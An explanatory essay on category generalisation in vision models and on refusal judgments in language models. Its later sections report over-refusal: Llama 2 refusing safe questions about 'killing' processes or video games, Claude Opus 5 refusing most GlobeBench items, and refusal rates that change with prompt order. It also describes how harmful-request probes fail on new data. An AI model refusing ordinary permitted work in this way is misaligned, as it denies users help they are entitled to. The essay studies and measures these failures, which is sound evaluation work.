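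The new subtypes studied by Su and colleagues make this even harder, because something like a new breed of dog has many familiar features. A detector based on confidence had a detection score of about 0.72 to 0.74 on three datasets and 0.56 on iNaturalist. A second detector, which measured how far a picture's activation was from the nearest known category, scored below the chance level of 0.5 on all four datasets. This means it rated new subtypes as slightly more familiar than known ones.

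This matters because ResNet-50 misclassified 43% of the new types of living thing, so many of them probably ended up close to the wrong category. It wouldn't matter if the networks put the new subtypes in the right category, since a dog of an unknown breed is still a dog.

### Does a better hierarchy cause better generalisation?

Models that mostly confuse things with closely related things tend to generalise better. *LCA-on-the-Line* (2024) measured how serious a mistake is by finding the most specific category that contains both the correct label and the model's answer. By this measure, mistaking a robin for a sparrow, which is also a bird, is less serious than mistaking it for a lorry, which shares only a very general category with it. Across vision and vision-language models, milder mistakes on ordinary test pictures correlated strongly with higher accuracy on pictures from a different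 distribution.

A correlation like this could arise because models with better visual features both make milder mistakes and cope better with new pictures. The measure also worked when the researchers built hierarchies by clustering the data instead of taking them from WordNet. A hierarchy based on likeness can therefore be enough for the prediction, so the correlation is weak evidence that representing membership is what helps.

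Changing how a model uses the hierarchy is a better test of cause. The same study found that aligning predictions with the taxonomy could improve generalisation. One method was to train with soft labels, which can give a model partial credit for mistaking a robin for another bird instead of treating every wrong answer as equally wrong. This is evidence that information about the hierarchy can help, but soft labels from any hierarchy can also make a model's predictions less extreme. Training with a shuffled hierarchy, which keeps the labels soft but removes the taxonomy, would show how much of the gain depends on the real categories.

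Other interventions have the same difficulty. Muttenthaler and colleagues' human-aligned training improved accuracy on new subtypes, but it also changed the models' whole measure of similarity. There is some evidence that training with hierarchical information improves generalisation, but it is unclear whether the improvement comes from a better representation of membership or only from a better measure of similarity.

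Larger models and broader data have reduced some of these errors. *From What to How* (2025) found that accidental visual cues misled CLIP less than they misled linear classifiers, and that larger versions of CLIP did better. But CLIP did worse than the linear classifiers with ambiguous names such as "crane", which can mean a bird or a machine. More data isn't always enough. CLIP learned from 400 million captioned pictures, but in the waterbirds test it was more sensitive to backgrounds than CLIPpy, a modified version trained on 12 million.

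In experiments by Su and colleagues, prior training on ImageNet made new subtypes easier to detect, raising the distance-based score from 0.45 to 0.75, and reduced overconfidence. But it left the drop in accuracy on new subtypes essentially unchanged.

Broad data also makes generalisation harder to measure. Hundreds of millions of captioned pictures probably include many Dalmatians described as dogs, so if a model trained on them recognises another Dalmatian, that may only show that its training data covered the breed. Wider coverage is still useful in practice, because fewer cases will be unfamiliar. As with BioCLIP 2, testing a model on unseen animals would mean leaving them out of training, which is expensive for the largest models.

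## When can a model's category judgments be trusted?

Mistaking one dog breed for another rarely matters much, but a mistake matters more when a decision depends on it, as when a language model refuses a request because it has classified the request as harmful. Some harmless requests resemble harmful ones and some harmful requests look innocent, so a model that judges by resemblance can get both wrong.

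### How to kill a Python process

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe questions that use alarming language, such as how to "kill" a Python process, which means to stop a running program. There are 25 questions of each of ten types, including figures of speech, violence in video games and historical events. The researchers then changed as few words as possible in these questions to produce 200 clearly unsafe ones, for example by replacing "a Python process" with "a person".

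The two questions in a pair have most of their words in common, so a model that refuses whenever it sees "kill" will get one of them wrong. A model that refuses everything would do perfectly on the unsafe questions, so both refusal rates matter. These are the original results, counting only full refusals:

| Model | Safe questions refused | Unsafe questions refused | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
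| Llama 2 70B with its original safety instructions | 38% | 99.5% | 61.5 |
| Llama 2 70B without them | 14% | 97.5% | 83.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.8% | 23.5% | 22.7 |
| Mistral 7B with safety instructions | 9.6% | 87.5% | 77.9 |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 97.5% | 91.1 |

Röttger and colleagues blame "lexical overfitting", meaning the models were too sensitive to certain words. This fits most of the mistakes, but some of Llama 2's refusals suggest a different problem. With its original instructions, it fully refused 24 of the 25 questions about safe contexts such as video games, although its replies mostly acknowledged the context. It seems to have had the information it needed and refused anyway.

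XSTest is also only part of a crossed test. It has lookalikes and typical harmful requests, but few atypical ones, meaning harmful requests in innocent wording, because its unsafe questions are clearly unsafe. A model could do very well on XSTest and still miss those atypical requests. Röttger and colleagues warn that a good score doesn't show general strength.

### Refusals in 2026

Newer models rarely fail XSTest. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, tested six models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models refused 0.4% to 2.8% of the XSTest questions, but 15.2% to 45.2% of those in FalseReject, a newer collection of safe requests that look unsafe. FalseReject may be harder, and developers have also had since 2023 to train their models on questions like those in XSTest.

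Refusal rates also depend heavily on the subject. Claude Opus 5 refused none of the 1,490 requests about laboratory protocols in *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026), while Gemini 3.6 Flash refused 7.1%. But Claude Opus 5 refused 64% of the items in *GlobeBench* (2026), which tests how well models simulate environments in text. Anthropic attributed nearly all of these refusals to a restriction on cyber content. A model's low refusal rate in biology is therefore weak evidence of how often it will refuse requests about computer security.

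*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) applies matched prompts to biology. It has 47 protein-design tasks, each written in three versions. The versions differ mainly in whether the protein is a harmless human one, one from a serious pathogen, or one that is either a toxin or from a tightly controlled organism. In May 2026, the refusal rates of 19 models on these prompts ranged from under 1% to about 95%.

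The researchers measured how well each model told the versions apart with

J = refusal rate for the highest-risk version − refusal rate for the harmless version

A model that refuses 90% of the highest-risk prompts and 80% of the harmless ones scores 0.10, while one that refuses 50% of the highest-risk prompts and 2% of the harmless ones scores 0.48. Grok 4.20 had the highest score, 0.787, though six models refused more prompts overall. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions without refusing more of the highest-risk prompts, so it must have refused more of the harmless ones.

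A weakness of this score is that it counts every refusal of a highest-risk prompt as correct, even though those prompts describe legitimate research. A model that helped with all three versions would score 0, though some biologists might prefer that model.

### What do probes for harmful requests detect?

Some developers hope to catch harmful requests with a probe that reads the model's activations. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained such probes on models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. The probes were over 98% accurate on new prompts from the datasets used in training, but only 0% to 43% accurate on harmful prompts from other datasets.

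Random guessing would be right about half the time, so these probes must have learned a cue that usually indicated the wrong label on the new data. To identify it, the researchers replaced the harmful content in prompts with harmless content but kept the sentence structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes correctly classified only 8% to 37% of these prompts as harmless. When the researchers reworded some of the harmless prompts, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. The probes also misclassified 40% to 80% of XSTest's safe questions as harmful.

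They had therefore learned much more about phrasing and alarming words than about harm. That was enough for high accuracy on familiar data, where a simple classifier that only counted words and short phrases was usually over 95% accurate.

The models themselves may still recognise harm. When Wang and colleagues asked three of them directly whether prompts were safe, the models were right at least 96.5% of the time on each of four datasets. The researchers conclude that the models understand harmfulness and the probes fail to find it. I think this goes too far, because the datasets contained ordinary harmful and harmless prompts, which a model could often tell apart by alarming words. Asking the same question about the bread prompts and XSTest would be a better test.

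### Does harmfulness form a taxonomy?

A robin is a bird no matter who asks about it or why. The subjects of requests can also form a hierarchy, since a question about rat poison is a question about poison. But a question doesn't inherit harmfulness from its broader subject. Parents ask about poison to keep their children safe, and a model that treated every question about poison as harmful would refuse to help them.

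Purpose matters as well as subject. Weidener and colleagues wrote 15 further prompts about the same types of high-risk protein that explicitly aimed at harm and had no protective or medical purpose. The researchers treat refusal as clearly correct for these prompts, which they couldn't do for the research prompts on the same subjects. Eight of the 19 models refused at least 95% of the time, while three refused only about 1%.

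Whether a model refuses a request also depends on what the answer would provide. Jordan took 265 cases in which a model sometimes refused a request for something usable, such as instructions or code, and rewrote each as a request for an explanation of the same topic. In 263 cases, the model then answered every time. These refusals therefore didn't depend on the topic alone, although the change in wording may explain part of the effect.

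Sometimes the text doesn't contain enough information to settle the question. Suppose 1,000 people send exactly the same question and five of them intend to misuse the answer. No label for the text is right for all 1,000. If p is the probability of misuse, H the harm it would cause and B the benefit to an honest user, refusing is better when

p × H > (1 − p) × B

With p = 0.005, the harm has to be more than 199 times the benefit. So two questions with the same probability of misuse can deserve different answers if their stakes differ.

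Harmfulness is more like "furniture" or "planet" than "bird", because people have to decide where its boundary goes. An auditor can check whether a model follows its developer's policy, but no independent fact determines whether a borderline case is harmful.

### Regions instead of distances

When a category has a clear hierarchy, developers can build it into the model. A concept bottleneck model first scores a picture on a list of human-readable concepts, such as "fur" or "animal", then predicts a label from those scores alone. Each score is often the cosine between the picture's vector and the concept's vector. Because the model scores each concept separately, it can report "dog" without also reporting "animal".

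Uyterlinde, Mishra and Mettes (2026), in *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models*, give each concept a region and treat the concept as active when the picture falls inside it. In an invented example on a number line, "animal" covers 0 to 20 and "dog" covers 16 to 20, so their centres are 10 and 18. A model that uses distance instead counts a concept as active when the picture falls within 3 of its centre.

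| Picture | Position | Active by distance | Active by region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 17 | Dog | Dog, animal |
| Cat | 5 | Neither | Animal |

The dog's picture is 7 away from the centre of "animal", so a model that uses distance leaves out "animal". Containment also has a direction, since the dog region lies inside the animal region and not the reverse.

In the real model, the regions are cones in hyperbolic space, a curved space that has exponentially more room further from its centre, much as a tree has more branches further from its trunk. General concepts lie near the centre and have wide cones. The angle from a cone's axis to its edge is

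ω = arcsin(2K ÷ (r√c))

where r measures how far the concept lies from the centre, K is 0.04 and c, the curvature of the space, is 0.1. A concept at r = 0.3 has an angle of about 57°, and one at r = 0.6 has an angle of about 25°. If φ is the picture's angle from the axis, the concept's score is

score = max(0, η − φ ÷ ω)

With η = 1, only pictures inside the cone score above zero. The researchers tested η values from 1.2 to 1.5, at which pictures somewhat outside the cone also score above zero.

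They measured consistency as the proportion of active narrower concepts whose parent was also active:

| Setting | Scenes: cosine | Scenes: cones | ImageNet: cosine | ImageNet: cones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| η = 1.5 | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| η = 1.2 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.33 |

The cosine and cone scores in this table come from different underlying models. When both methods used the same model, the gap was larger (0.44 against 0.84 for scenes with η = 1.5).

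The paper calls these scores hierarchically consistent "by construction", but that claim is too strong, since even in the best case 16% of active narrower concepts lacked their parent. Regions guarantee consistency only when the child's region lies entirely inside the parent's. Training penalises children outside the parent's cone but doesn't rule them out, and setting η above 1 widens every cone, which can push part of a nested cone outside its parent.

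Cones improved accuracy much more when the model could use only a few concepts per decision. With about ten concepts per decision on ImageNet, cones gave 34.6% accuracy, compared with 15.5% for cosine scores from the same underlying model. With no limit on concepts, the figures were 58.1% and 57.9%.

The regions also make mistakes easier to correct. When a user switches off "animal", the model also switches off every concept inside the "animal" region. In simulated corrections, Uyterlinde and colleagues corrected 19% more wrong predictions with regions than with cosine scores.

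### Consistent and wrong

A model can also give a specific label and a parent category that match but are both wrong. Xie, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model*, trained one classifier for specific labels and another for their parent categories, with a penalty for mismatches such as "golden retriever" and "cat". On pictures of 200 bird species, the penalty raised agreement between the two classifiers from 87.5% to 89.6%.

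But the predicted species belonged to the correct parent group for only 84.3% of the pictures, so the two classifiers must have agreed on the wrong group for at least 5.3% of them (89.6 minus 84.3). Someone who checked only whether the answers matched would have accepted all these mistakes.

Inconsistent answers are a useful warning, because at least one must be wrong. But the broader answer can be less accurate. On ImageNet, the parent-level classifier was right 81.5% of the time, while looking up the parent of the specific label was right 87.8% of the time.

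### When "bird" is the better answer

A model that is unsure of the species can give a broader answer. Whether it should do so depends on how much each type of mistake costs. Let s be the probability that its best guess at the species is right and g the probability that the group containing that species is right. Suppose that a correct but broad answer costs 2 because it leaves out detail, the wrong species in the right group costs 10, and the wrong group costs 20. The expected costs are

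species: 10(g − s) + 20(1 − g)

group: 2g + 20(1 − g)

| Picture | s | g | Expected cost of naming the species | Expected cost of naming the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 2.36 |
| Blurred | 0.40 | 0.95 | 6.50 | 2.90 |

The model should name the species in the clear picture and only the group in the blurred one. In general, the group is the better answer when

cost of lost detail ÷ cost of the wrong species < 1 − s ÷ g

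Averages from Xie and colleagues show why a model shouldn't always give the broader answer. Their model named the correct species 75.4% of the time, and the species it named was in the right group 84.3% of the time. Under the rule, always naming the group would be better only if losing the detail were less than 11% as bad as naming the wrong species.

The rule also depends on trustworthy probabilities. A model as overconfident about new subtypes as the ones Su and colleagues tested would name the species too often. The penalty for choosing the wrong group is the same in both formulas, so a broader answer doesn't help with lookalikes. For example, a model that mistakes a bat for a sparrow would still be wrong if it answered "bird."

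How serious a mistake is depends on the decision the answer will be used for. *LCA-on-the-Line* measures seriousness by how far apart the two categories are in the taxonomy, which can be badly misleading. The edible Caesar's mushroom and the deadly death cap belong to the same genus, so confusing them would count as a mild mistake. Naming only the genus wouldn't tell someone whether the mushroom was safe to eat.

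### What an outsider can check

A user or auditor can test many of these things without seeing inside the model. The most useful step is probably to write matched pairs of safe and unsafe requests, like XSTest's, based on the work the model will do, then compare how often the model refuses each kind. The test should also include harmful requests that use no alarming words, and the auditor should keep some questions private so that developers can't train on them.

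Another check is to change something that shouldn't affect the judgment. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) asked models to choose between a certain outcome and a gamble. On one task, Claude Opus 5.5 refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% when the certain outcome came first. The order doesn't change the request, so at least one of these rates must be wrong.

Small tests can't establish that failures are rare. A model that fails on 11% of questions of some type still has about a 5% chance of passing 25 in a row. Results can also go out of date, because providers may update a model without changing its name. Only one of the nine models in Jordan's main experiment was a fixed version.

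A refusal isn't good evidence about how the model itself classifies a request, because outsiders are usually testing a whole service, which may include a separate filter. Weidener and colleagues found the same general reason, safety policy, behind 99.8% of the Claude models' refusals, and they suspect that how they accessed the models matters more than the models' weights. The filter that blocked Claude Opus 5.5's answers returned no reason. Whether the model or a filter refused doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know if the service will answer.

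### What access adds

An auditor with access to the system can run the model without the filter and see whether the model or the filter is refusing. If the developer also provides the training data, the auditor can search it for the test questions. Access to activations allows the auditor to use probes and interventions, but these need the same care as any other test. An auditor who tried the probes from *False Sense of Security* only on familiar data would have seen 98% accuracy and might have approved them.

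Access can also help explain a false refusal. Jordan cites earlier work which found that models represent whether a request is harmful separately from whether to refuse it. Llama 2 could therefore have refused to discuss video games because it classified the questions as harmful, in which case it would need better examples of the boundary between harmful and harmless requests. It could also have classified them as harmless and refused anyway. Teaching it more about harm might not help then, because the fault would lie in how it used its judgment.
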